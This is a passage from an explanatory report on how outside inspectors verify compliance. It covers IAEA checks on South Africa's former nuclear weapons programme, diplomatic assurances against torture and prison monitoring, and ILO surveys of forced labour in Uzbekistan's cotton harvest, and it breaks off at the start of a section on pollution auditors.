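The agency's inspectors returned to the records instead. During four more visits, they questioned officials and re-examined particular periods when the plant had been running or shut down. The explanations they obtained substantially reduced the discrepancy, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The agency concluded that the balance was consistent with the uranium fed into the plant, given the usual uncertainties in such data. It did not publish the remaining discrepancy in kilograms. Cochran's figures came from a talk Stumpf gave that July, so they may already include some of the corrections.

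### How much the plant could have made

Since the balance could not rule out that a bomb's worth of uranium was hidden, the inspectors also checked how much the plant could have produced, a check that did not depend on the tails. Enrichment takes electricity and running time, so a plant that secretly enriched extra uranium would have had to run longer, or with more of its stages working, than its declared output required.

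South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. The inspectors said these were not enough and obtained accounting records, electricity figures and registers of uranium entering and leaving the plant. Many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, although the inspection rules required operators to keep them for only five years. The inspectors sampled the records at random and looked more closely at periods when production had changed. They compared power use, the hours each stage was available, and the uranium registers.

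Some interruptions were long. In August 1979 a runaway reaction between the uranium gas and its hydrogen carrier gas shut the plant down. It restarted in April 1980 but delivered no highly enriched uranium until July 1981. By September 1993 the team had examined many thousands of records, along with technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant's process. It concluded that the amount South Africa had declared was consistent with what the plant could have made. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) also describes operating problems that left the plant producing less weapon-grade uranium than expected.

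This is better evidence than the balance, because a forger would have had to make 15 years of operating logs and product registers agree with each other and with about ten years of power figures. But electricity figures existed only from 1980, after the plant had made the uranium for the first bomb. South Africa also withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers. Those papers matter because imports are part of the "receipts" in the balance, and because a plant fed with partly enriched uranium can make more bomb material for the same effort. The team analysed samples and found no evidence that South Africa had fed imported enriched uranium into its plants, but it could not check the suppliers' side of the transaction.

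### Tracing the bombs

Next, the inspectors had to establish that the uranium in storage was the uranium from the bombs. The Atomic Energy Corporation had supplied it to Armscor, the state arms company, which built five of the six bombs. Both organisations had kept accounts, so the inspectors could compare their records of what went to Armscor and what came back. They concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had been returned and was under inspection when the agreement took effect.

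The rest of each bomb was harder to trace. Staff had cut up, melted or detonated the sensitive parts and recorded the dismantling in brief handwritten lists. But the bombs' construction logbooks and some damaged components survived. Inspectors compared the logbooks with the lists and checked the identification numbers on the remaining parts, which matched. They also interviewed the programme's principal staff about its timing and scope.

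South Africa had no records of dismantling its earlier experimental devices or the non-nuclear parts of its first device, which it had kept for a possible demonstration test. It also had not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experiments, so the inspectors could not draw up a balance for it. Officials said they had regarded the uranium as ordinary metal. The inspectors had no sign that a substantial amount was missing.

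Kelley estimates that investigating the weapons took about 30 person-days in the field, compared with hundreds for the uranium accounts. The agency had many accountants but normally employed no weapons designers, and its statute barred it from spreading weapon designs.

Keeping the surviving evidence was also dangerous, since a drawing that helps an inspector confirm what a bomb looked like could help someone else build one. The team recommended that South Africa destroy any remaining components, photographs and drawings that revealed important dimensions. It asked the authorities to keep the archive records for three more months in case questions came up, and then destroy them.

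### Visits and the test shafts

South Africa offered the agency visits "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason", although the treaty did not require it to open its former weapons sites in this way. Stumpf says the country volunteered because it had seen how easily formal special inspections became confrontational in Iraq and North Korea. Kelley reports that South Africa granted every request.

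The inspectors visited sites beyond those South Africa had listed. They saw the bomb workshops and vaults, a purpose-built store in an ammunition depot, and a disused coal mine where the first device had once been kept. At the Alkantpan firing range they found no apparent link to the nuclear programme. At another firing site they unexpectedly detected highly enriched uranium, which looked like evidence of undeclared work until they traced it to contamination from a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium.

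Inspectors watched South Africa disable only one part of the programme, the two Kalahari shafts. The agency and the government agreed to treat a shaft as useless once restoring it would be harder or more expensive than digging a new one. Between 26 and 30 July 1993, workers filled the shafts with sand and cast plugs of reinforced concrete at several depths.

South Africa set two limits on the inspections. Inspectors could not investigate the weapons programme's foreign suppliers, because disclosure could have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. They also could not ask about the aircraft or missiles that might have carried the bombs. Kelley considers both limits reasonable and says they did not prevent the team from reaching its conclusions. But the limit on investigating suppliers removed a useful source of evidence independent of South Africa's own accounts.

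### What stayed uncertain

The government had good reason to want inspectors to believe it, since it was trying to end the country's international isolation and no longer saw much use for the bombs. The inspectors could also measure the stored uranium, whereas those searching for Soviet biological weapons had no comparable material to measure. Even so, they could have confirmed little if the plant's managers had thrown away their old records after five years, as the rules allowed.

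In September 1993 the agency reported that its findings were consistent with the programme South Africa had described and that it had no indication of any undeclared facility. Stumpf called the outcome a "positive verdict" by the agency's General Conference. Member states were more cautious in the IAEA resolution, where they took note of the report and asked South Africa to remain transparent.

The agency had not yet explained a separate discrepancy at the larger plant that made reactor fuel. Kelley dates the official completion of checks on the first inventory to 1995, citing *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), an article in the agency's bulletin. The agency did not until 2010 formally conclude that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, and analysing some of the uranium waste took until 2012.

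Nobody can now check whether the documents destroyed in March 1993 would have supported South Africa's account. The inspectors had logbooks, uranium records and witnesses, but could not compare them with the full design and production files. Kelley's first recommendation for future cases is to destroy no evidence until inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. Kelley also says that the agency's own files on the daily work in South Africa went missing in the late 1990s, and that some turned up in 2008 but were then shredded.

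## The ban on torture: diplomatic assurances and visits to prisons

Torture leaves no stock of material for inspectors to measure. The best witness is often the prisoner, and after the inspectors leave, he is still in the custody of the people he would be accusing. The UN Convention against Torture forbids governments to send anyone to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing he would be in danger of torture. A government that wants to deport someone to such a country may therefore ask it for a diplomatic assurance, a written promise to treat that one person properly.

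### Sweden's agreement with Egypt

Ahmed Agiza, an Egyptian, applied for asylum in Sweden in September 2000. An Egyptian military court had sentenced him in his absence to 25 years in prison for belonging to a terrorist group. Swedish migration officials thought he might qualify as a refugee, but the security police considered him a threat, so the officials passed the case to the government. The UN Committee against Torture's *Agiza v. Sweden* (2005) is the main account of what followed. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication No. 1416/2005* (2006) concerns Mohammed Alzery, whom Sweden deported with Agiza, and includes the text of Egypt's promise.

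On 12 December 2001 a senior Swedish official gave a memorandum to an Egyptian representative. It set out Sweden's understanding that the two men would receive a fair trial, that no Egyptian authority would subject them to "inhuman treatment or punishment of any kind", and that Egypt would not execute them. Egypt replied in writing that it fully understood every item and would act as its constitution and law required. Egyptian law already made torture a serious crime, yet Egypt widely tortured detainees. Neither document mentioned visits, though Sweden later said it had told the Egyptians that its diplomats should be able to see the men in prison.

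The Swedish government rejected both asylum claims on 18 December and deported the men that evening on an aircraft the CIA had offered. At a Stockholm airport, masked American agents cut off the men's clothes, shackled them and hooded them while Swedish police watched. Nobody could appeal against the decision, and Agiza's lawyer received formal notice of it the next day.

Sweden's ambassador first saw the two men on 23 January 2002, five weeks after they arrived. They had just spent 30 days under interrogation at a security service site in another part of Cairo. The prison warden and five other Egyptian men sat in on the meeting, and Egyptian staff took notes. The prisoners still complained of blindfolds during interrogation, cells 1.5 metres square, lack of sleep, blows from guards and threats against Agiza's family. The ambassador wrote that he could not tell whether this was true, and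 that neither man had claimed "systematic, physical torture" even when he asked directly.

He took the complaints to the Egyptian security service, which replied that such accusations were to be expected from terrorists. The two sides agreed that embassy staff would visit once a month and give a few days' notice. His Egyptian contact added that if the rumours of torture continued, they would have to discuss together how to have them refuted.

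Alzery later said that after the January visit interrogators tortured him with electric shocks, while doctors put ointment on his skin to prevent scars. When the ambassador returned on 7 March, neither man mentioned torture. Agiza said it would be good if the ambassador could come as often as possible. At the ambassador's request, Agiza took off his shirt, and there were no marks. An Egyptian official remarked afterwards that Agiza was clearly hinting that he had been mistreated. The ambassador recorded this remark in his report but still concluded that nothing suggested torture.

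A year later Agiza told the ambassador outright about electric shocks. When the ambassador asked why he had not said so before, he answered that it no longer mattered, because he would be treated the same whatever he said. According to his lawyer, his first fully private meeting with Swedish representatives was in July 2004, and before that meeting an officer warned him that "we have ears and eyes".

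By March 2005 embassy staff had made almost thirty visits. They usually met Agiza in the prison superintendent's office for about 45 minutes, over soft drinks. Such visits might prove little, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that guards have tortured a prisoner, and that a tortured prisoner would say so in front of the warden only 10% of the time. If he says nothing, the probability of torture falls only to 47%. If he would speak up 60% of the time in private, his silence there would lower the probability from 50% to 29%. Repeated supervised visits add less evidence than independent visits would, because the prisoner has the same reason to keep quiet each time.

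### Why the UN committees rejected the arrangement

The UN Committee against Torture ruled in May 2005 that Sweden had broken the ban on sending people to face torture. Sweden knew, or should have known, how Egypt treated detainees, especially those held for political or security reasons. It also knew that foreign intelligence services were interested in Agiza, and its own police had watched agents mistreat him at the airport. Diplomatic assurances that "provided no mechanism for their enforcement" could not outweigh this evidence of risk. The committee did not decide whether Egypt had tortured Agiza, because Egypt had not accepted the committee's power to hear individual complaints.

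One member, Alexander Yakovlev, dissented. He argued that most of the evidence came from after the deportation, and that Sweden had obtained the kind of guarantee that the UN's special investigator on torture had recommended in 2002. But the investigator had also asked for a system to monitor the prisoner's treatment, a condition Yakovlev left out when he quoted the recommendation.

In November 2003 the same committee had accepted these assurances in a case brought by Agiza's wife, partly because Swedish diplomats were regularly monitoring compliance. Sweden had withheld from it the prisoners' complaints recorded in the ambassador's report of his first visit. Sweden later explained that publicity might have led to reprisals if the complaints were true, or damaged relations with Egypt and the embassy's access to the prison if they were false. These risks were real, but the Egyptian officials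 in the room had already heard the complaints, so secrecy mainly kept them from the people reviewing Sweden's conduct. The committee ruled that Sweden had also failed in its duty to cooperate.

The UN Human Rights Committee found that the visits began after the period when the men were most at risk, and that Sweden did not insist on private access or bring medical and forensic experts, even after serious allegations emerged. Egypt refused requests for an independent inquiry. In November 2004 its foreign minister said it would be technically difficult to prove, several years later, that no ill-treatment had taken place.

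### Britain's agreement with Jordan

Britain's agreement with Jordan was much more detailed. Omar Othman, a Jordanian preacher better known as Abu Qatada, had received asylum in Britain in 1994 after saying that Jordan had tortured him. Jordanian courts later convicted him in his absence over two bomb conspiracies. The two governments signed a memorandum on 10 August 2005, and the next day Britain told him it intended to deport him. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Othman (Abu Qatada) v. the United Kingdom* (2012) describes the memorandum's terms.

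If Jordan detained him within three years of his return, he was entitled to prompt visits from an independent body, at least once a fortnight, with private interviews. The governments chose a Jordanian organisation, the Adaleh Centre for Human Rights Studies, to make the visits. A monitor would travel with him from Britain. Staff trained to recognise signs of torture would visit without notice, arrange medical examinations if they were worried, and report to the British government.

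Othman appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a British tribunal that can hear secret evidence. The tribunal relies on a state's assurance only if keeping it would make the person safe, the state gave it in good faith, there are objective grounds to expect the state to comply, and someone can verify that it has. It called the Agiza case a clear warning. According to the tribunal, the Swedes had felt that asking to see Agiza would show a lack of confidence in Egypt, whereas Adaleh's staff were expected to visit Othman three times a week in the early period of detention.

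The tribunal also saw weaknesses. Adaleh was small and had never done this work, and in June 2006 Jordan had refused to let the UN's special investigator on torture into an intelligence service site, although it had agreed to his visit. The tribunal still decided that regular visits would protect Othman, even if the visitors lacked specialist expertise. It also relied on the support of Jordan's king and the role of senior intelligence officers in negotiating the memorandum.

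When the case reached the European Court, the judges set out the factors by which they assess an assurance. In a few countries the general situation is so bad that no assurance can be enough. Elsewhere the Court considers:

- whether it has seen the terms;
- whether they are specific or vague;
- whether the person who gave the assurance can bind the state;
- whether local authorities can be expected to follow a promise made by the central government;
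- whether the treatment in question is legal or illegal in the receiving state;
- whether that state belongs to the European Convention on Human Rights;
- how long and strong its relations with the sending state are, and whether it has kept similar promises;
- whether outsiders can objectively verify compliance, including through unrestricted access for the person's lawyers;
- whether the state has an effective system against torture, cooperates with international monitors, and investigates and punishes torturers;
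- whether it has ill-treated this person before;
- whether courts in the sending state have examined the assurance.

The Court weighed Jordan's record on torture and Othman's account of his earlier detention against the assurances' detailed terms, their approval at the highest level and Jordan's close relations with Britain. It accepted the monitoring for much the same reason as the tribunal, and noted that Adaleh had grown. By September 2009 Adaleh had ten full-time staff and twenty part-time medical and legal experts, and Britain had given it £774,898. But it had almost no record of monitoring prisoners, so the judges relied largely on its plans for doing so.

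British courts did not always require independent monitoring either. The tribunal repeatedly accepted assurances from Algeria, which had refused such monitoring, according to IRR News' *Abu Qatada decision causes alarm*. A paper published by the UK government lists the rejection of Colonel Gaddafi's assurances among the government's defeats in court. In that case, the tribunal thought the Libyan regime was too changeable to rely on.

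The Court still blocked Othman's deportation because it saw a real risk that Jordan would retry him using evidence obtained by torture, according to its press release, *ECtHR rules that the deportation of Abu Qatada from the UK* (2012). The crucial evidence was statements from two other defendants, who said interrogators had tortured them. The British tribunal had thought it "very improbable" that the Jordanian court would exclude these statements. Monitors visiting Othman in prison might have protected him from torture, but they could not undo what had happened to the other defendants years earlier.

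Britain and Jordan then agreed a treaty that required prosecutors to prove that such statements had been given freely. The Council of Europe's member governments, which supervise compliance with the Court's judgments, closed the case after concluding that Britain had taken the necessary measures. Britain deported Othman in July 2013, and a Jordanian court acquitted him of both sets of charges in 2014.

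### Fear of reprisal

Amnesty International opposes diplomatic assurances in principle because it sees them as a way around the absolute ban on torture. After the Agiza ruling, Human Rights Watch (2005) urged other governments, including the United States, to heed it. Both organisations and the British group JUSTICE jointly submitted objections in Othman's case. They argued that skilled torturers leave few marks and that victims are often too frightened to tell monitors what happened.

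When monitors visit only one prisoner, his guards will know who made any complaint they raise, even if they interview him in private. For this reason, according to the three groups, the Red Cross never visits just one detainee. If monitors interview twenty prisoners in private and report a complaint without identifying details, a guard who guesses at random has only a 5% chance of picking the person who made it. Outside evaluators who interview staff at AI companies face a similar problem.

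The groups also doubted that either government would want to reveal a breach. The receiving state would have to admit to torture, and the sending state would have to admit that it had handed someone over to torturers, which could jeopardise future deportations.

The British government replied that Adaleh's staff would interview Othman in private and could alert the British embassy if anyone obstructed them. It added that Othman was so well known that any ill-treatment would cause an outcry in Jordan, and that a breach would seriously damage relations with Britain. Sweden had also argued that publicity would protect Agiza. But a Canadian court, in a case about deportation to China that the European Court summarised, pointed out that fame protects a prisoner only if people can find out what is happening to him, and that torture takes place in secret.

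Othman also argued that fear of scandal gave Jordan little reason to treat him well, because he could make a false allegation at any time and it might hurt Jordan as much as a true one. Prompt medical examinations reduce this problem by giving outsiders a way to test an allegation.

### Bodies that visit whole prisons

Permanent visiting bodies have a better chance of protecting the people who talk to them, because they can see many prisoners in one visit. The International Committee of the Red Cross has a right under the Geneva Conventions to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians, but in most other situations it needs the government's agreement. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture works under a 1987 treaty. The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, in force since 2006, created a UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture and requires each member state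 to have a national visiting body.

| Body | Entry without notice | Private interviews | Records | Return visits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | By agreement with the authorities | A condition of its visits | Registers the prisoners it sees | A condition of its visits | Reports confidentially to the authorities |
| CPT | Any place at any time, once it has notified the state of a visit to the country | Yes | Yes, with regard to national law and professional ethics | Periodic visits, and others as needed | With the state's consent; may issue a public statement if the state does not cooperate |
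| UN Subcommittee | Chooses the places, after notifying the state of its programme | Yes | Yes | Regular visits, with short follow-up visits possible | With the state's consent, with exceptions if the state publishes part of a report or refuses to cooperate |
| National bodies | Choose the places; the Protocol does not mention notice | Yes | Yes | Regular visits | The state must publish their annual reports |

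These rights apply only in states that choose to join. Othman's lawyers pointed out that Jordan had refused to ratify the Optional Protocol. The CPT declined to monitor diplomatic assurances, so governments could not use its reputation to support their own agreements.

The Optional Protocol forbids officials to punish anyone for giving information to the UN Subcommittee, whether the information is true or false, so a prisoner is protected even if he cannot prove his complaint. But visitors have to check that officials obey this rule, which is one reason they return. If a team has recorded whom it interviewed, it can ask for the same people on the next visit and investigate if one of them has been moved or has changed his story.

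Confidential reporting helps visitors get in. A government that expects public criticism may refuse entry, and the Red Cross often works in places it has no legal right to enter. But outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished report found abuse. Publication lets courts, journalists and other governments use the findings, but it can expose witnesses if the details identify them.

The two treaties combine the approaches. Reports stay confidential unless the state agrees to publish them, but a state that refuses to cooperate can lose that protection. The Optional Protocol also addresses selective quotation by letting the Subcommittee publish the rest of a report if a government publishes part of it. Sweden's ambassador had no such power when his government passed on the reassuring parts of his first report and left out the complaints.

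### Which measures reduce torture

Richard Carver and Lisa Handley tried to measure how well torture prevention works in *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016). They and a team of researchers examined the years 1985 to 2014 in 16 countries, including Argentina, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Norway, Turkey and Britain. The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), a Geneva organisation that promotes prison monitoring, commissioned the work.

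They first needed a reliable measure of torture. In the International Law Observer, a law blog, they explained that the existing indices contained too many erroneous changes in reported torture. Better monitoring can produce such an error. Suppose guards torture 100 people in a year and outsiders learn of 10 cases. After visits begin, torture falls to 60 cases, but outsiders learn of 24. Reported torture has more than doubled even though torture has fallen by 40%.

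Carver and Handley therefore made their own torture score for each country, checking annual human rights reports against other documents and interviews. They grouped preventive measures into four indices, covering safeguards in detention, investigation and prosecution of torturers, monitoring bodies, and complaints bodies. They calculated how closely each index correlated with the torture score.

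Safeguards in detention, such as prompt access to a lawyer and telling the prisoner's family about the arrest, had the strongest association with less torture. Prosecution and monitoring had a weaker positive effect, International Law Observer reports. Complaints bodies had no detectable preventive effect, although they may still provide a remedy for individuals. Practice in police stations mattered more than the law on paper. The result fits the Agiza case. The embassy's visits began after the 30 days of interrogation, and a lawyer present from the first day might have seen much more.

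According to APT's *Does torture prevention work?*, torture fell in all 16 countries and the study demonstrated that prevention measures reduce it. The study's correlations can't establish cause that firmly. A country that moves from dictatorship to democracy may let detainees see lawyers, prosecute torturers, invite monitors and stop torturing in the same few years, all because its government has changed. A decline in torture may also lead to more visits, since a government that has stopped torturing has less reason to keep visitors out.

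The study is also a weak test of the Optional Protocol. APT notes that the study was not designed to evaluate monitoring bodies under that treaty, and that only two of the countries had a working national body at any point in the period studied. Most of the evidence on monitoring therefore comes from other kinds of visitors.

The physician Hans Draminsky Petersen objects to ranking the measures at all. In *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, he writes that the study did not analyse how the measures interact, and that some may work fully only in combination. For example, police may let prisoners call a lawyer because they know that a visiting team will check the custody register. The statistics would then count the lawyer's visit under safeguards in detention, although the call might never have happened without the monitors. Petersen also criticises the study for leaving out ill-treatment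 that falls short of torture, which is how Sweden classified the complaints from its ambassador's first visit.

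## Forced labour in Uzbekistan's cotton harvest

Around two million people in Uzbekistan, one in eight adults, pick cotton by hand each autumn. For decades the government forced many pickers into the fields by ordering schools, hospitals and other public bodies to supply them. People who refused could lose their jobs or benefits. The workforce was too large to hide, so outsiders could easily find pickers, but they had difficulty learning which ones had come unwillingly, because those people might be afraid to say so.

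### The bans and the pressure behind them

Uzbekistan officially banned child labour in the harvest from 2009, according to Innovation Forum's *Forced labour still picks Uzbek's cotton*, but officials kept sending children to pick. Human Rights Watch found that they sent far fewer after 2013, mainly because the government told them to mobilise adults instead. A monitor who counted only children would have recorded great progress and missed the adults sent in their place.

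Foreign buyers and lenders pressed for more. The Cotton Campaign, a coalition of human rights groups, trade unions and business associations, asked clothing companies to pledge not to use Uzbek cotton. Inside Denim's *Cotton Campaign lifts Uzbek cotton boycott* (2022) dates the pledge to 2009, and 331 brands and retailers eventually signed it. The World Bank was funding half a billion dollars of farming projects in the country. Its loan agreements required the government to obey laws against forced and child labour, and Human Rights Watch's *Uzbekistan Forced Labor Linked World Bank* (2017) notes that the Bank could suspend the loans if it had credible evidence of violations.

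The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, had been studying the harvest since 2013. In 2014 it agreed to monitor forced and child labour for the World Bank. *Measuring Forced Labour in an Authoritarian Context* (Lasslett and Gstrein, 2018) traces the agreement to allegations that the Bank's money was supporting projects linked to these practices. The Bank, whose own projects were under suspicion, helped to finance the monitoring through a fund it set up with support from the European Union, the United States and Switzerland.

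### Two accounts of the same harvests

The ILO began monitoring for the Bank with the 2015 harvest. It covered ten regions that year, while a government council monitored the rest, according to the US government's *2015 Findings on the Worst Forms of Child Labor*. The head of the ILO project later told VOA, the American broadcaster, that his teams had always worked in every province and district.

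According to Russell's *Uzbekistan still using forced labour in 2015* (2015), the ILO reported that child labour had become "rare and sporadic" in 2015 but found convincing evidence that adults were still being forced to work. After the 2016 harvest, the ILO concluded that Uzbekistan had phased out organised child labour. It still saw a risk of forced labour for students and for staff of schools, hospitals and other public bodies, according to a summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Despite some improvements, govt. continues to use forced labour in cotton fields* (2017).

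Independent Uzbek monitors described the 2016 harvest differently. The Uzbek-German Forum for Human Rights (later the Uzbek Forum), working with Human Rights Watch, reported that at least two schools in one district had ordered 13- and 14-year-olds to pick cotton after class. Its observers saw children in a field and heard a teacher order them to hide.

Such monitors took considerable risks. Uktam Pardaev, who watched the harvest independently before joining the ILO's teams, recalled that plain-clothes police regularly followed him. The authorities detained him for 15 days and fined him over this work in 2012 and 2015. Cotton Campaign's *ILO Report Reaffirms Forced Labor in Uzbekistan* called for his release and for the government to drop charges against another activist, Dmitry Tihonov. In 2017 an American labour rights group complained that the authorities routinely detained and harassed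 monitors, according to Asia-Plus' *Human rights activists call for pressure on Uzbekistan* (2017).

The ILO, by contrast, worked with the government's consent. Its 2015 manual called for random, unannounced visits and private interviews. Kristian Lasslett, a criminologist at Ulster University, and Vanessa Gstrein reviewed the ILO's report on the 2017 harvest at the invitation of the ILO project's chief adviser. They concluded that the ILO had not obtained informed consent or adequately protected pickers' identities, and that pickers risked retaliation. They also thought the ILO team was too close to the government. The same unit measured forced labour and trained officials to prevent it, so a poor result would have reflected badly on its training.

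Pickers also had reason to give the answers officials wanted. *Forced Labor In Central Asian Cotton Fields Disrupts Schools, Hospitals* (2025), a news report on that year's harvest, quotes an anonymous teacher whose superiors had ordered staff to tell anyone who asked that they had come voluntarily. Even if many teachers in a field give a visitor the same answer, they may only be repeating what their superiors told them to say.

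Part of the disagreement was over whom to count. Lasslett and Gstrein, citing the ILO among others, put the workforce at about three million and the coerced share at roughly a third, or about a million people. A later ILO chart gives 13 or 14% for the early years of its monitoring, which would be about 400,000. The gap probably depends a good deal on how coercion is defined. If a hospital director asks nurses to pick for two weeks and mentions no penalty, a monitor who counts only people who felt threatened might leave most of them out, while one who counts everyone sent by an employer would include them all. Russell's figure for 2015, more than a million people, is broader still, because it covers people compelled to grow cotton as well as to pick it.

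### Counting by telephone

By 2017 the ILO was also running telephone surveys. Its *2020 third-party monitoring of child labour and forced labour* (2021) describes the method. A computer generated all 60.58 million possible Uzbek mobile numbers and dialled them at random, in proportion to each region's working-age population. A local consultancy interviewed 8,000 people aged 18 to 50 between 12 and 28 November 2020, when the harvest was almost over.

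The interviewers never asked directly about forced labour. They read out a list of ordinary activities, such as watching soap operas or visiting a doctor, and asked only how many of them the person had done that year. Half the respondents heard four items. The other half heard the same four plus a fifth: picking cotton out of fear of losing a job, salary or benefits. If X̄ is the average answer for the long list and Ȳ the average for the short one, the estimated share of people forced to pick is

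θ̂ = X̄ − Ȳ.

If the averages are 2.14 and 2.10, for example, the estimate is 4%. The interviewer can't tell who the 4% are unless somebody answers "five". The ILO used two different lists and gave each person the long version of one and the short version of the other, so all 8,000 people contributed to both comparisons.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. The ILO states a margin of 1.3 percentage points for the whole sample and 3.6 to 4.0 points for the 900 to 1,100 pickers it expected to reach, but it used the formula for a yes-or-no question, and counts from the lists vary much more than yes-or-no answers. If people's totals have a standard deviation of one item, and their answers to the two lists are independent, the margin is about 3 points for all 8,000 respondents and nearly 9 points for 1,000 pickers. The ILO found that 12.9% of adults in this age group had picked cotton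 and that about 4% of pickers were forced, or roughly 0.5% of everyone surveyed, which is far too small a share to measure with a margin of 3 points.

Fear can also keep people out of the sample. If 10% of pickers were forced and they were half as likely as the others to agree to an interview, the survey would show a rate of about 5%, however many numbers the interviewers dialled.

The ILO's published figures for forced labour fell every year from 2018. UzDaily covered the results for the 2018 harvest in *International Labour Organization admits the progress of Uzbekistan*, Apparel Views covered those for 2019 in *ILO reports fall in forced labour in Uzbek cotton fields*, and Just Style covered those for 2021.

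| Harvest | Interviews | Pickers the ILO counted as forced |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 11,000, in the fields, in groups and by telephone | 7% |
| 2019 | More than 7,000 | Under 6%, or 102,000 people |
| 2020 | More than 9,000, all by telephone or online | About 4% |
| 2021 | 11,000 | About 1% |

The ILO also said that the number of forced pickers fell by 40% between 2018 and 2019, which implies about 170,000 in 2018. The total workforce shrank from some 2.4 million to 1.75 million over the same period, while the forced share dropped only from about 7% to 6%, so most of the fall came from having fewer pickers overall.

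The reported drop from 6% to 4% in 2020 is well within the likely error of the list question. The longer decline is easier to believe, partly because higher pay could help explain it. Farmers paid pickers about 200 soums a kilogram in 2015 and 1,000 to 1,500 in 2020, before allowing for inflation. The pandemic also sent many migrant workers home in 2020, and they needed the money, so officials had less need to force anyone to pick.

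### The activists join

The ILO did not answer the questions Lasslett and Gstrein sent it in June 2018, or a reminder in July. But it changed how it worked. It engaged eight local activists in 2018, 15 in 2019 and 16 in 2020. They included Pardaev and Azam Farmonov, who had spent 11 years in prison. In its report on 2020, the ILO insists that no government official took part in the monitoring or saw the data. An outside ethics board approved the methods.

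Under the ILO's procedure for field visits, each team had an ILO monitor, an independently recruited interpreter and an Uzbek activist. They gave every picker in the field a sheet explaining the monitoring and stayed for up to four hours. Pickers could talk to them privately in the field or contact the ILO's office later, so the farmer could not know who had said what. During the pandemic, the monitors telephoned from home instead, and interviewed 931 pickers, 37 farmers and 19 others involved in the harvest. One monitor, Nazifa Kamalova, thought the calls made the monitors more independent of local officials. Pardaev found that some people still did not feel comfortable speaking openly.

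The monitors kept no contact details, so nobody could trace a complaint to the person who made it. But without those details, the monitors also could not call a picker later to ask whether anyone had punished him. The 2015 manual had allowed return visits to check for reprisals.

Other criticisms still applied. The project still trained labour inspectors while measuring forced labour, although Lasslett and Gstrein had recommended separating the two jobs. It also still relied on telephone polls. The labour ministry issued the activists' badges, which let them work without harassment but made their access depend on an official permit. Activists who wanted to register their own organisations with the justice ministry still faced obstacles.

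The Uzbek Forum went on publishing separate reports. *Unfinished Work in the Fight Against Forced Labor* (2020), its report on the 2019 harvest, listed soldiers, emergency workers and employees of banks and public utilities among the groups sent to pick. It also described workers who were afraid to refuse because the person recruiting them had power over them. By 2020 the ILO was also counting people who feared a penalty even if nobody had threatened them, which brought its definition closer to the Uzbek Forum's. The ILO also counted replacement pickers, people hired to take someone else's place, on the assumption that the person who paid them had been under pressure.

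These reports complemented the surveys because a local monitor who knows which school has emptied can find a violation that a random telephone call would almost certainly miss. But such cases cannot show what share of two million pickers came unwillingly.

### Lifting the boycott

In January 2021 the ILO said that systematic forced labour had not occurred in the 2020 harvest and suggested that governments and companies encourage responsible buying of Uzbek cotton. The Cotton Campaign kept its boycott for another harvest. It ended the boycott on 10 March 2022, the day the Uzbek Forum published its report on the 2021 season (Cotton Campaign, 2022). The Diplomat's *The Boycott of Uzbek Cotton Is Over* (2022) reported that the Forum had found "no systemic or systematic, government-imposed forced labor" for the first time in nearly a dozen years.

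The ILO had announced a similar result a week earlier, but its full report was not due until 29 March. Inside Denim describes the Forum's findings as the main reason for the decision. Relying on the Forum was sensible because it had contradicted the government for years, at some risk to the people who worked with it, and had little to gain from declaring success too early. The Forum and the ILO had collected their evidence separately, although both depended on pickers being willing to talk.

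The ILO still counted about 1% of pickers as coerced. Nearly half of these pickers reported that representatives of the *mahalla*, the neighbourhood body that helps to distribute social benefits, had made direct or perceived threats over those benefits. In 2023, President Shavkat Mirziyoev nevertheless told the UN General Assembly that Uzbekistan had "completely eliminated" forced labour.

Once the boycott ended, local officials had less to fear from being caught using forced labour. Buyers could boycott Uzbek cotton again, but that would require persuading hundreds of companies to leave a supplier they had just returned to.

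### The harvests since

Uzbekistan had too few cotton pickers in 2024, which made that harvest a harder test of whether forced labour had ended than the 2020 harvest, when returning migrants were looking for work. According to The Diplomat's *Pickers and Clusters* (2025), the Uzbek Forum still found that the country had effectively eliminated large-scale forced labour imposed by the state, but it criticised the government for backtracking on earlier legal reforms.

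On 26 September the following year, Mirziyoev declared a ten-day "emergency" campaign to prevent harvest delays. In *Will Uzbekistan Finally Solve the Problem of Forced Labor Through Mechanization?* (2026), the Uzbek Forum describes isolated cases in 2025 of residents having to pick cotton or pay for a replacement when too few people volunteered. *Forced Labor In Central Asian Cotton Fields Disrupts Schools, Hospitals* reports that rights groups and local media saw forced labour returning under labels such as "voluntary participation".

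In February 2026 the Forum and Human Rights Watch published a report on farmers rather than pickers, based on interviews with 75 farmers in six regions and Karakalpakstan. The state had stopped forcing people to pick cotton, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uzbekistan Cotton, Wheat Farmers Exploited, Abused* (2026), but it still coerced farmers into growing cotton and wheat. One farmer said that the police and the prosecutor's office interfered in his work. Umida Niyazova, the Forum's founder, told The Times of Central Asia that earlier debate had focused on pickers. A survey of pickers would have missed this pressure on farmers even if every picker had answered truthfully.

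In January 2021, the ILO expected that replacing production quotas with a market would probably stop officials from sending people out to pick late in the season just to meet a target. Five years later, farmers still described official quotas and threats. An official who has to deliver a fixed tonnage has a reason to force people to pick cotton in any year when too few volunteer.

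## Auditors paid by the firms they inspect

In Uzbekistan the ILO measured forced labour while training the officials responsible for preventing it, so it had some reason to hope for good results. Commercial auditors often have a stronger reason. A firm that must show it meets a pollution limit or labour standard usually chooses and pays its own auditor, and it can hire a different one the next year if it dislikes the report. Four economists tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat by changing the arrangement for about half of a group of polluting factories and comparing them with the rest.

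### Pollution audits in Gujarat

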